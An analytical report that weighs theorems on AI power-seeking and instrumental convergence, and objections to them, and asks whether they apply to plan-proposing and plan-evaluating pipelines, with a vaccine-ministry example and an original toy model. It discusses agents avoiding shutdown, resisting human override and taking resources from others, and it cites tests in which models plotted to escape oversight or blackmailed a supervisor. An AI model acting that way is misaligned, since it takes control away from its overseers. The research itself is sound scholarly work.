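An optimal policy is the best possible one for its reward function, and nobody expects a real AI system to find it in a complicated world. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with retargetability, the condition Turner mentions in his reply to Bensinger. The parameter that redirects the choice can be a reward function, but it can also be something with no obvious connection to goals.

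In one example, a Pac-Man player can be caught by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. A utility function gives these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders, and the player always chooses the outcome with the highest value.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
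| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two of the six orders lead to the ghost. In each of these, swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry gives an order that leads to the cherry, and swapping the values of the ghost and the apple gives one that leads to the apple. These swaps produce four different orders, so twice as many orders favour staying alive as favour dying. Turner and Tadepalli count choosing either fruit as power-seeking because the player has to stay alive to reach it.

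The general theorem compares a smaller set of outcomes A with a larger set B. It requires n ways of rearranging the parameter, and these have to meet three conditions:

1. Each rearrangement turns any version of the parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The rearranged versions are all among the versions under consideration.
3. The rearranged versions are all different from one another.

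If these conditions hold, then in every orbit

(versions that favour B) ≥ n × (versions that favour A).

To prove the result, suppose that k versions in an orbit favour A. Applying the n rearrangements to each of them gives n × k results. The first condition ensures that these all favour B, the second that they stay in the orbit, and the third that none is counted twice. So at least n × k versions favour B. In the table, k and n are both 2, which gives the four orders that lead to fruit. It follows that at least n/(n + 1) of the versions in each orbit favour B or are neutral, which is two thirds when n is 2 and 99.8 per cent when n is 500.

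*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectured but did not prove that an action leading to 500 times as many options would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli later proved a version of this. As a consequence, Turner writes in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a larger proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

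The theorem does not require the player to be good at maximising utility. A player who always chose the lowest value would also avoid the ghost in four of the six orders, as would one who chose at random but strongly favoured higher values. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the options' expected utilities, if B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. This covers picking the best of several randomly drawn options, which resembles what a pipeline does.

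A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, because rearranging the utilities never changes its choice. It is also useless for any other purpose. A pipeline whose executor could only lease one particular site would be safe in the same way, but the ministry couldn't use it for anything else.

Another of the paper's examples suggests some caution about the ratios. A player reads a number from 1 to 6, goes to the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise survives. Five of the six settings lead to survival, although there are still only two kinds of fruit. This ratio comes from how the procedure uses its settings, not from how many things a survivor can do. The theorem counts settings, so it measures the tendency to seek power only to the extent that the settings correspond to different outcomes in the world.

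### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli applied these ideas to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Their analysis is mathematical and partly informal, and they did not train any new AI systems for it. The player has five possible first moves, one of which is going down. If a reward function assigns values directly to moves, at least four times as many rearrangements of those values favour one of the other four moves as favour going down.

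That tendency has little to do with power. Suppose a player could survive the first few seconds only by going down. If the reward depended only on the first move, most reward functions would still favour some other move, and the player would die. If the reward depended on where the player ended up, most reward functions would favour going down, because only a living player can reach the many later situations. So whether the mathematics predicts power-seeking depends on what the criterion scores. An evaluator that judged a plan by its first step would have no particular tendency to favour power, but one that judged it by the eventual result might.

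Turner and Tadepalli then considered the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because there are more places, point totals and combinations of items. If a procedure picks the reachable screen with the highest reward, most reward functions lead it out of the room. The strength of the tendency is roughly the number of screens outside divided by the number inside.

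A real learning algorithm can only be retargeted to places it can find. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, does not learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards cannot send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, explores much better, and the authors expect it to be much more retargetable. They speculate that retargetability is generally what makes an algorithm impressive. If so, better systems will show stronger tendencies to seek power. This is plausible for a pipeline too, since its evaluator can only choose among the plans that the proposer finds.

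### Resources, and goals that come from training

The theorems so far concern options and barely cover resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model centred on resources. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent assigns resources to each region, which determine what it can do there. The agent's utility is the sum of the values of the regions' final states, and it chooses the best strategy available.

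An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a way of gaining resources from a region without a lasting loss, such as building solar panels that generate as much energy as they took to make. If a cheap lunch in such a region is compatible with an optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy involves taking resources from the region. If those resources would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy involves taking some. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

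They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. It can permanently ruin a bit by burning it for a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip another bit. If it does not care about one region, and enough bits elsewhere are still 0, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one. If it does care about the region, it burns the bits there or sets them to 1, leaving at most one at 0. Either way, people living there who liked their bits as they were would lose out.

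Unlike the counting theorems, this result holds for an individual goal and involves no rearrangements, so one has to check its conditions case by case. For example, the theorem does not cover buying the vial and filter firms if the ministry resells them at a loss, because the purchase is then not a cheap lunch. The model also assumes that the agent fully understands its universe and can work out the best strategy in it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this may reveal little about what a limited system would find.

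Another gap is that developers do not choose goals at random. They train a system until it behaves well, which rules out most of the goals in any orbit. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether the tendency to seek power survives training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour during training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". An agent that learned the second goal will run past a coin that someone has moved.

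Training cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only in states the agent never visited. Krakovna and Kramar put the agent in a new state from which it can't reach any state it saw in training, and let it choose between shutting down and continuing. If shutting down is optimal under some reward function compatible with training, they swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could visit repeatedly. The new reward function fits the training equally well, but it makes continuing optimal because the agent can collect the large reward many times instead of once. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine states are enough to make that at least 90 per cent.

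Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that the result depends on. The agent has to learn a goal, and it has to be equally likely to learn any goal in the compatible set. There must be finitely many states and actions. No reward can be negative, because shutting down could then be a way to avoid losses. The discount rate also has to be high enough for repeated visits to add up. If the agent reaches a state after ten steps and can then stay there for ever, the discounted visits to that state add up to 3.9 at a discount rate of 0.9, so it is worth more than a single visit to a shutdown state with the same reward. At a rate of 0.5, they add up to only 0.004, and the swap fails.

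The assumption of equal likelihood is probably the hardest to defend. Training methods favour some goals over others even when those goals fit the data equally well, and a system that has learned to accept shutdown in many situations may well accept it in a new one. But the result is still a reply to the simple objection that training removes the problem by selecting good goals, because training tests a goal only in the situations that occur during it. Likewise, if developers trained an evaluator on people's ratings of ordinary building plans, those ratings would not determine how it scores a plan unlike any that people had rated.

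### What remains conjecture

The main theorems of Turner and his co-authors show that at least half of the rearrangements of any criterion favour the larger set of outcomes or are neutral, provided that the larger set contains enough copies of the smaller one and the decision procedure responds to the criterion in the right way. The theorems do not show how likely anyone is to use those rearrangements. Most rearrangements of the ministry's criterion are ones it would never choose, such as one that awards full marks to an empty field. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others. It also says that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though Turner and his co-authors suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

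Critics including the philosopher David Thorstad have questioned how much follows from such results. Tarsney, whose definition of power is close to Turner's, points out that Bostrom's claim is supposed to hold across a wide range of goals and environments, so a theorem that makes substantial assumptions about either can give it only limited support. The theorems clearly make such assumptions, but they are still useful because they show that a tendency towards power can come from the structure of a decision problem.

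The results prove less about harm to other people. Turner and his co-authors conjecture that, when the discount rate is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. They say that they do not yet have a formal understanding of when POWER-seeking takes power away from others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. In his dissertation, Turner predicts, but does not prove, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world.

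POWER is defined for a single agent, and everyone else appears only as part of how the world responds to that agent's actions. One agent can gain options without anyone else losing any, as when someone learns a language. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to showing a conflict, since an agent in their model may strip the resources from a region where people live, but only if it has a profitable way to do so. None of the theorems establishes whether the ministry's purchase of the vial manufacturer would harm other vaccine makers, which depends on how many vials there are and who else can make them.

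## Do the theorems apply to a system that proposes plans and picks one?

The theorems are about a single agent, but Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem can also apply to a pipeline that doesn't contain one. It needs only a rule that turns a parameter into a choice among outcomes, and the proof is the same whether one agent applies the rule or three separate parts do. In a pipeline, the parameter is the evaluator's criterion, because changing it changes which plan is chosen. The options are the outcomes that the proposed plans can reach. The decision procedure is the whole pipeline, from the request for plans to the result of carrying out the chosen plan.

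The results of a plan are rarely certain, so Turner and Tadepalli describe each option as an "outcome lottery", a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. A plan's score is the expected value of its outcomes.

### Drawing at random and keeping the best

The procedures that Turner and Tadepalli cover include the simplest possible pipeline. The proposer draws a fixed number of options at random from a pool, each with the same chance, and the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring one.

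Suppose the health ministry's pool contains three outcomes. In the first, it has only a vaccine plant. In the second it also runs an export business, and in the third it also controls the region's supply of vials. The second and third outcomes both require the ministry to buy its suppliers first. The proposer draws twice, with repeats allowed, and the evaluator keeps the outcome that ranks higher on its criterion. Of the nine equally likely pairs of draws, the highest-ranked outcome wins in five, the middle one in three and the lowest in one.

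| Rank of "plant only" under the criterion | Orders, out of six | Chance of "plant only" | Chance of buying the suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Middle | 2 | 3/9 | 6/9 |
| Lowest | 2 | 1/9 | 8/9 |

Under four of the six orders, the pipeline is more likely than not to buy the suppliers, as the theorem predicts. But averaged over all six, the chance of "plant only" is one third, which is its share of the pool. A pipeline that drew one outcome and skipped the evaluation would also end with "plant only" a third of the time, whatever the criterion. The theorem holds for that pipeline too, even though it does no evaluation.

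So the theorem does not show that selection makes power-gaining plans more common than they were among the proposals. The selection lift is the share of power-gaining plans among those selected divided by their share among those proposed, and in this example it averages 1. But the calculation treats every outcome as a separate proposal, while a real plan to buy the suppliers might leave open whether to export vaccines or corner the market in vials.

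### What the theorem requires of the plans and the scores

The result depends on two main conditions. One is that two plans leading to the same outcomes with the same probabilities must get the same score, whatever steps they contain and however well the proposer writes them up.

The other is that the power-gaining proposals include copies of the ordinary ones. A copy of an uncertain plan has the same probabilities attached to different outcomes. Having more power-gaining proposals isn't enough. Suppose the modest plan is certain to lead to "plant only", while two ambitious plans each lead to either exports or control of vials, one with chances of 70 and 30 per cent and the other with 30 and 70. If the criterion values the three outcomes at 10, 8 and 0 in some order, the modest plan wins under four of the six orders, even though there are twice as many ambitious plans. It wins when its outcome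 is worth 10, and also when its outcome is worth 8, because the better ambitious plan then scores only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds a more general version of this pattern. Gallow imagines an agent with random desires, where how much it wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants any other. If those desires also follow a normal distribution, the less an option leaves to chance, the more likely it is to be the agent's favourite. The value of an uncertain option is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, so it tends to fall near the middle and is seldom the highest. An ambitious plan with many uncertain steps therefore has a disadvantage that counting plans would not reveal.

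Even a plan that does contain a copy of its rival may have no advantage over it. Tarsney gives an example that also works for the ministry. A fixed plan has a 1/2 chance of producing a plant in the north, a 1/3 chance of one in the south and a 1/6 chance of none. A flexible plan lets the ministry choose later between two sets of chances:

- 1/3 north, 1/2 south, 1/6 none
- 1/6 north, 2/3 south, 1/6 none

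The top line is the fixed plan with north and south swapped, so the flexible plan includes a swapped copy of the fixed plan and an extra option. But the fixed plan wins under every criterion that ranks a northern plant higher, and the flexible plan wins under every criterion that ranks a southern one higher. The extra option improves the result only under criteria that would have selected the flexible plan anyway. If north and south are equally likely to rank higher, each plan wins half the time. An open option gets a plan selected more often only if it is the best choice under some criterion that would otherwise have selected a different plan.

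### A proposer that rarely offers such plans

The theorem for the simplest pipeline assumes that the proposer is equally likely to draw any plan in the pool, which will not be true of an AI model that learned from human plans. If the model never writes a plan to buy the suppliers, the evaluator cannot select one, whatever its criterion. Similarly, no reward could get the DQN algorithm to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

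A proposer that rarely writes such plans can also reverse the tendency. Suppose "plant only" makes up 98 per cent of the draws, and exports and control of vials make up 1 per cent each. In ten draws, there is an 82 per cent chance that neither of the other two appears. "Plant only" is therefore the more likely result under all six orders, including the two that rank it last.

The evaluator has more influence when there are more draws. From 35 draws on, the ambitious outcomes are more likely than not under the two orders that rank "plant only" last. From 69 draws on, they are also more likely than not under the two orders that rank it in the middle, so four of the six orders again favour buying the suppliers. With the same proposer and evaluator, the theorem can therefore fail for a pipeline that compares ten plans and hold for one that compares a hundred.

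The calculation also assumes that the pool of plans stays the same when the criterion changes. In Drexler's scheme the proposer reads the goal in its prompt, so a ministry that asked for a different result would get different plans. This probably makes the pipeline easier to retarget, since the proposer looks for ways to reach the new goal. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem allows for a changing pool, because its conditions concern only how the final choice responds to the parameter. But the short proof for fixed pools would no longer be enough, and someone would have to check those conditions for the whole pipeline.

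### An evaluator that scores the steps or the text

Many evaluators score plans partly or wholly on something other than outcomes. An evaluator might check each step against a list of approved actions, compare the plan with a precedent, or mark it for clarity. A criterion that scores steps need not favour power, as with the first move in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli consider such decision-making less worrying but also less useful in practice. A ministry that scored plans only by their steps would have no direct reason to expect the winning plan to produce a working plant.

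If an evaluator scores the text as a whole, each plan gets one score. If nobody knows which texts the criterion favours, each of ten plans has a one-in-ten chance of winning, whether or not it gains power. Gallow reaches a related result by describing outcomes in enough detail to record which option the agent chose. An agent with random desires is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, and each of n options has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being the favourite, or at least 25 per cent when there are three.

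An evaluator that scores steps or text could still favour plans that gain power because of how its scoring rule works. One that awards a point for every contingency a plan covers will give higher scores to plans with spare sites, while one that scores familiar plans higher will probably give a low score to a plan to buy an entire industry. The theorem doesn't cover either case, so the designers would have to examine the scoring rule.

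### A criterion that everyone already knows

The theorem also reveals little about a single known criterion. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on how AI systems might treat human override, notes that such results describe tendencies across possible objectives, not facts about any fixed agent. If the ministry ranks plans by cost, it doesn't matter what most rearrangements of that criterion would favour, since one can check directly whether the cheapest plan gains power.

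The answer may depend on what else the criterion includes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An evaluator may have no such values beyond its criterion. If it applies that criterion literally, the welfare of other vaccine makers affects the score only if the criterion mentions it.

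On Tarsney's simplest definition, one option gives more power than another if it makes available everything the other does and something more. Its best outcome then scores at least as high as the other's on every criterion that scores only outcomes. If the ambitious plan left the ministry able to do everything the modest plan allowed, no such criterion could rank it lower, and there would be no need to count rearrangements. But Tarsney notes that most if not all real choices involve trade-offs. In this case, a ministry that buys its suppliers can no longer spend the $300 million on anything else.

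Counting across criteria is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know the task. A company that sells a general-purpose pipeline to a thousand customers is in roughly that position, although it can expect some criteria to be far more common than others.

### A toy model of selection

The following toy model is original to this report. It treats a plan that leaves several outcomes open as one proposal, so we can measure what selection adds.

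The proposer writes q ordinary plans and r power-gaining ones. Each ordinary plan leads to one outcome. Each power-gaining plan leaves m outcomes open for the pipeline to choose among later. No two plans share an outcome. Each outcome's score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The evaluator has all the scores in advance, gives each power-gaining plan the score of its best outcome, and selects the plan with the highest score.

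The winner is always the plan that contains the best outcome overall. The power-gaining plans have rm outcomes between them and the ordinary plans have q, and each of these outcomes is equally likely to be the best. The probability that a power-gaining plan wins is therefore

rm / (rm + q).

Suppose one of ten proposed plans gains power and leaves nine outcomes open, while the other nine plans lead to one outcome each. The power-gaining plan then has nine of the 18 outcomes, so the system picks it half the time. A random choice among the plans would pick it one time in ten, so the lift is 5. If it left only three outcomes open, the system would pick it 3 times in 12, or a quarter of the time. If it led to a single outcome, the system would pick it one time in ten, the same as a random choice.

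The next table shows how often a power-gaining plan wins among ten proposals, with the lift in brackets.

| Power-gaining plans among the ten | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% (1) | 25% (2.5) | 50% (5) |
| 2 | 20% (1) | 43% (2.1) | 69% (3.5) |
| 5 | 50% (1) | 75% (1.5) | 90% (1.8) |

Adding more power-gaining plans makes it more likely that one of them is chosen, but it doesn't create lift. When m = 1, the share selected equals the share proposed in every row. When m is greater than 1, the lift falls as power-gaining plans become more common, because they increasingly compete with one another. If p is their share of the proposals, the lift is m / (1 + p(m − 1)), which is close to m when such plans are rare and falls to 1 when every proposed plan gains power.

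The same contrast appears if the proposer splits the flexible plan into nine plans, each of which buys the suppliers and commits the ministry to a particular use for them. There are now nine such plans and nine ordinary ones, so a plan that buys the suppliers still wins half the time. But these plans also make up half of the proposals, so the lift is 1. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow gave a similar reason for a bias towards early choices that allow more choices later: more complete plans begin with them. In a pipeline, that bias comes from the proposer if it writes out every plan separately, and from the evaluator if a single proposal leaves the later choices open.

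The total number of proposals has no effect in this model if the proportions stay the same. If ten plans in a hundred are power-gaining and each of those ten has nine open outcomes, a power-gaining plan also wins half the time. If only one plan in a thousand is power-gaining, it wins about 0.9 per cent of the time. A single power-gaining plan was enough to win when the evaluator scored every such plan above every ordinary one, but here an ordinary plan can still lead straight to the best outcome.

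### What the evaluator can foresee

Any continuous distribution would give the same probabilities as the uniform one, as long as the scores are independent and all follow the same distribution. Independence is harder to justify. If the ministry's nine spare sites are all on one river, a single flood could ruin them all, so they may be worth little more than one site. If the open outcomes always had identical scores, the plan would do no better than a plan with m = 1.

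Assuming that the evaluator predicts every score correctly has a larger effect and can cause errors in either direction. The table below shows the chance that one power-gaining plan among ten proposals wins under three ways of scoring it.

| How the evaluator scores the plan | m = 3 | m = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all the scores and credits the best open outcome | 25% | 50% |
| Knows all the scores and credits the average of the open outcomes | 2% | 0.6% |
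| Knows none of the scores but expects a good choice later | 100% | 100% |

Taking the average makes sense if chance determines the outcome, or if the evaluator doesn't predict that anyone will use the options. The average of nine random scores is usually close to 0.5, while the best of nine ordinary plans usually scores about 0.9. The flexible plan then wins far less often than it would if the system picked a proposal at random.

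An evaluator that knows none of the scores must give every ordinary plan the same expected score of 0.5. If it expects the ministry to learn more before choosing, it gives 0.75 to a plan with three open outcomes and 0.9 to a plan with nine, so a plan that leaves more outcomes open always scores higher. Ignorance about the future therefore strengthens the preference for open options, as long as the evaluator trusts someone to choose well later.

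Gallow thought that early choices that allow more choices later are also at a disadvantage, because they leave more to chance, and he did not know which of the two biases would be stronger in a given decision. The toy model removes the disadvantage by assuming perfect foresight. A real evaluator will have some of the scores and estimate others, and its output may not show whether it has counted the choices that a plan postpones. The ministry could instruct it to ignore them. The ministry's pipeline would then less often select plans to buy suppliers, but it would also undervalue a second site that the ministry might need if the first one floods.

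## Do the objections to the theorems also hold for evaluators?

Philosophers who doubt that power-seeking theorems predict what AI systems will do have mostly argued about single agents with their own desires. A pipeline instead has a criterion for evaluating plans, which weakens some of their objections but not others.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that are often called instrumental convergence. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival depends on the third claim, but many authors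 define instrumental convergence as the first.

The first claim differs from the second because people have competing values, as in Thorstad's example of the bank he would not rob. The second and third claims differ in degree. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad says people don't try to rule the world partly because they expect to fail and partly because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

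The expectation of failure restrains an evaluator too, because a plan to take over a country will usually get a low score for probability of success. But an evaluator has no equivalent of a person's distaste for such a plan unless the ministry writes competing values into the criterion. The ministry would have to think of those values beforehand, whereas a person's sense of fairness also covers cases that nobody anticipated.

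So the objection from competing values is weaker against an evaluator with a single criterion. The distinction of degree still holds, but it doesn't count against the vaccine example. Buying up suppliers could hurt other vaccine makers without endangering humanity, so someone who rejects Catastrophic Goal Pursuit can still expect a pipeline to do this.

### When the evaluator is a language model

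A language model acting as an evaluator might apply its own values. Thorstad discusses a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives tumours to every living person to run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. He concludes that language models are much less likely than simpler systems to exploit a badly stated goal.

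A language model used as an evaluator might then give the ambitious plan a lower score even if its prompt mentioned only success. But Thorstad's exchange is weak evidence for this, because he asked the model what it would do and named the horrific option himself. An evaluator usually gets a narrower question, such as how likely a plan is to work. It can correctly answer "85 per cent" even if it would reject the plan when asked whether to carry it out. The plan may also be unobjectionable, since buying a filter company is lawful and fairly ordinary. And if moral objections did lower the estimate, the forecast would be less accurate, so a ministry that trained its evaluator for accuracy would tend to remove the effect.

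Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the general tendency could remain. But we know that language models learn from human writing and that developers usually train them to avoid causing harm, which makes an aversion to taking power more likely than an attraction. This supports Thorstad, provided that the aversion affects the score.

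Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, are less reassured by the record of current models. They cite tests in which leading models plotted to escape oversight or tried to blackmail a supervisor to avoid being shut down. These results are a reason not to take a model's stated values at face value, but the models were acting as agents, so the tests don't show how a model would score somebody else's plan for a factory.

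### Shutdown and cancellation

Thorstad next objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. Their clearest practical result is that many agents would avoid shutdown. If an agent already wanted to disempower humanity, this would help explain why people couldn't switch it off, but it doesn't show that the agent would want to disempower anyone. Turner and his co-authors conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. He adds that power, defined as the ability to achieve goals, is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales.

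This objection mostly doesn't apply to the pipeline. The evaluator compares a plan that includes buying the suppliers with one that doesn't, so the resources are part of the plan and not a by-product of avoiding shutdown. For the same reason, though, the results about shutdown give little support to the claim about pipelines. The proposer loses nothing if the ministry switches it off after it has written its plans.

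The closest equivalent is the cancellation of the project. *The Veto Variable* argues that if people can revoke a goal, the chance that they will lowers its expected achievement. The argument applies to each goal separately and doesn't require counting rearranged goals. This is the paper's answer to Gallow, who questioned what follows from choosing desires at random. Suppose the modest plan would succeed 78 per cent of the time if nobody cancelled it, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a new minister will cancel it. Its overall probability of success is then about 70 per cent. Contracts that cut the risk of cancellation to 2 per cent would raise this to about 76 per cent.

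The argument assumes that the agent doesn't value being overruled as a way to correct its mistakes. An evaluator that scores only whether the plant opens fits this assumption, because it counts every cancellation as a failure, even if demand for the vaccine has collapsed and cancelling is the right decision. However, *The Veto Variable* concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The easiest way to avoid cancellation may be to keep the minister well informed and the project on budget.

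### Dreamland

Thorstad also tries to use the counting argument against its own conclusion. He takes the small world from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* and replaces its single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Everything the agent can do there is harmless, such as counting sheep.

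If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the options in either of the two rooms. By the theorem on keeping options open, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function then favour entering Dreamland as favour entering a room. Defenders of the theorem can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and count sheep, but then telling AI systems about Dreamland would easily remove the danger. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it abandons the counting argument. If an agent values a thousand harmless states no more than one, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

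The ministry could create its own version of Dreamland by padding the list of proposals. In the toy model, one power-gaining plan with nine open outcomes wins half the time against nine ordinary plans. If the ministry adds 990 plans that build no plant and each fill a warehouse with a different arrangement of empty boxes, the power-gaining plan's chance falls to 9 in 1,008, or about 0.9 per cent, because the model gives every outcome an independent random score. But an evaluator that scores plans by their probability of producing a working plant gives all 990 a zero and selects the same plan as before.

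Dreamland is therefore a good objection to counts that treat trivial differences as separate outcomes, including the count in the toy model. But it doesn't affect the ambitious plan's 15-point lead under a known criterion, because that lead doesn't come from counting outcomes.

### Values that could easily have been different

Even a correct count of rearranged values may reveal little about an agent, since the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad thinks the most natural way to make the count relevant is to say that an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, because slightly different training could have given it a rearranged version of its values, and most of those versions would make it oppose shutdown.

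Thorstad rejects this with an example. He values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would happily rob her, but it is implausible that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of rearrangements of the values that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one. He argues that a superintelligent agent with a reasonable capacity for moral learning would be in a similar position.

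Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers Thorstad's paper, although they published it earlier. They rearrange only the rewards that training could not distinguish. Thorstad could reply that moral learning carries over to new situations, which their assumption of equally likely goals leaves out.

The objection has less force against a pipeline in one respect, because a pipeline's criterion is easy to change, whereas Thorstad's values would be hard to swap. Customers change the criterion whenever they write a new prompt, so what the pipeline would do under other criteria matters for tasks it will soon be given. Customers still don't choose among rearrangements at random, so Thorstad is right that the share of rearrangements favouring power is a poor estimate of how often the winning plan will gain power. A company that sells the pipeline can make a better estimate by looking through the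 tasks its customers have set and counting how often the winning plan gained power.

### What follows from random desires

Gallow grants the premise that Thorstad disputes by giving the agent in his model, Sia, random desires. Each possible history of the world gets a random number for how well it would satisfy those desires. The numbers are independent and have the same mean, and each is as likely to fall above the mean as below it by any given amount. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value.

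Gallow derives three biases from this model:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Acts with more predictable results have an advantage if the numbers are normally distributed, but it can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, their chances of being Sia's favourite are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
- **Keeping the same desires.** Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and choose later between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them gives Sia the better of two possibilities, while changing them gives it one. If all three possible histories have the same distribution of values, Sia keeps its desires two thirds of the time.
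- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes whose values are equally uncertain, it waits on the first day 90 per cent of the time, because the first prize is the best only one time in ten.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better cognition. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk death. The agent, Sia, can take the safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. If Sia picks a complete strategy at the start and sticks to it, it will probably pull the trigger, because more of the strategies begin with doing so.

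He also thinks the three biases are too weak to make catastrophe the default outcome. A bias only means that an act is more likely than it would be if every option were equally likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to say 500,000,000. The biases also don't clearly favour eliminating humanity. The outcome of an attempt would depend on how people responded, which leaves a lot to chance, and Sia might face fewer decisions in a world without other agents.

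These results hardly change what we can conclude about an evaluator whose criterion we know, but they count against the broader claim that evaluators favour power-gaining plans whatever the criterion is.

Gallow also argues that an agent may not pursue power even when it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. Some people replied that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the superintelligence's desires. For a pipeline's evaluator, the drawbacks are whatever its criterion subtracts from a plan's score, so whether Gallow's point applies depends on the criterion. A criterion that ranks plans by success alone subtracts nothing.

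### Replies to Gallow

One reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that it wrongly compares complete plans, when the thesis of instrumental convergence concerns the steps that the best plans have in common. Gallow's central result is that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. But if nine of ten equally promising plans begin by buying the suppliers, the preferred plan will begin with that purchase 90 per cent of the time, even though each plan is equally likely to be preferred.

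The reader's own example doesn't rely on having more plans of one kind. An agent can make small changes to a set of numbers that describe the world, or first improve its technology and then make changes ten times as large. In 100 steps of 0.01, it can move one of the numbers by at most 1. If it spends the first step on technology, it can move that number by up to 9.9. Goals that require raising the number by 5 or lowering it by 7 need the improvement.

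This objection seems right, and it applies directly to pipelines. An evaluator compares complete plans, and safety depends on how often the winning plan contains a power-gaining step. In the reader's example, Gallow was unsure whether the larger number of plans with such a step would outweigh the bias against leaving things to chance.

Other readers rejected the assumption that the values of different histories are independent, because similar histories should have similar values. This similarity changes both effects for an evaluator with a specific task. If the only criterion is a working plant, a plant with an export business gets the same score as a plant with control of the vial market. An ambitious plan is then neither penalised for leaving open which of them will happen nor rewarded for being able to choose between them. Its score depends only on how reliably it produces a plant.

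Gallow replied to one critic that anyone who dislikes his distribution should propose a better one. Another reader answered that every distribution is arbitrary except the one that real training produces, and thought it far from obvious that this one favours harmful goals. For a pipeline, the record of customers' tasks would provide a distribution that isn't arbitrary.

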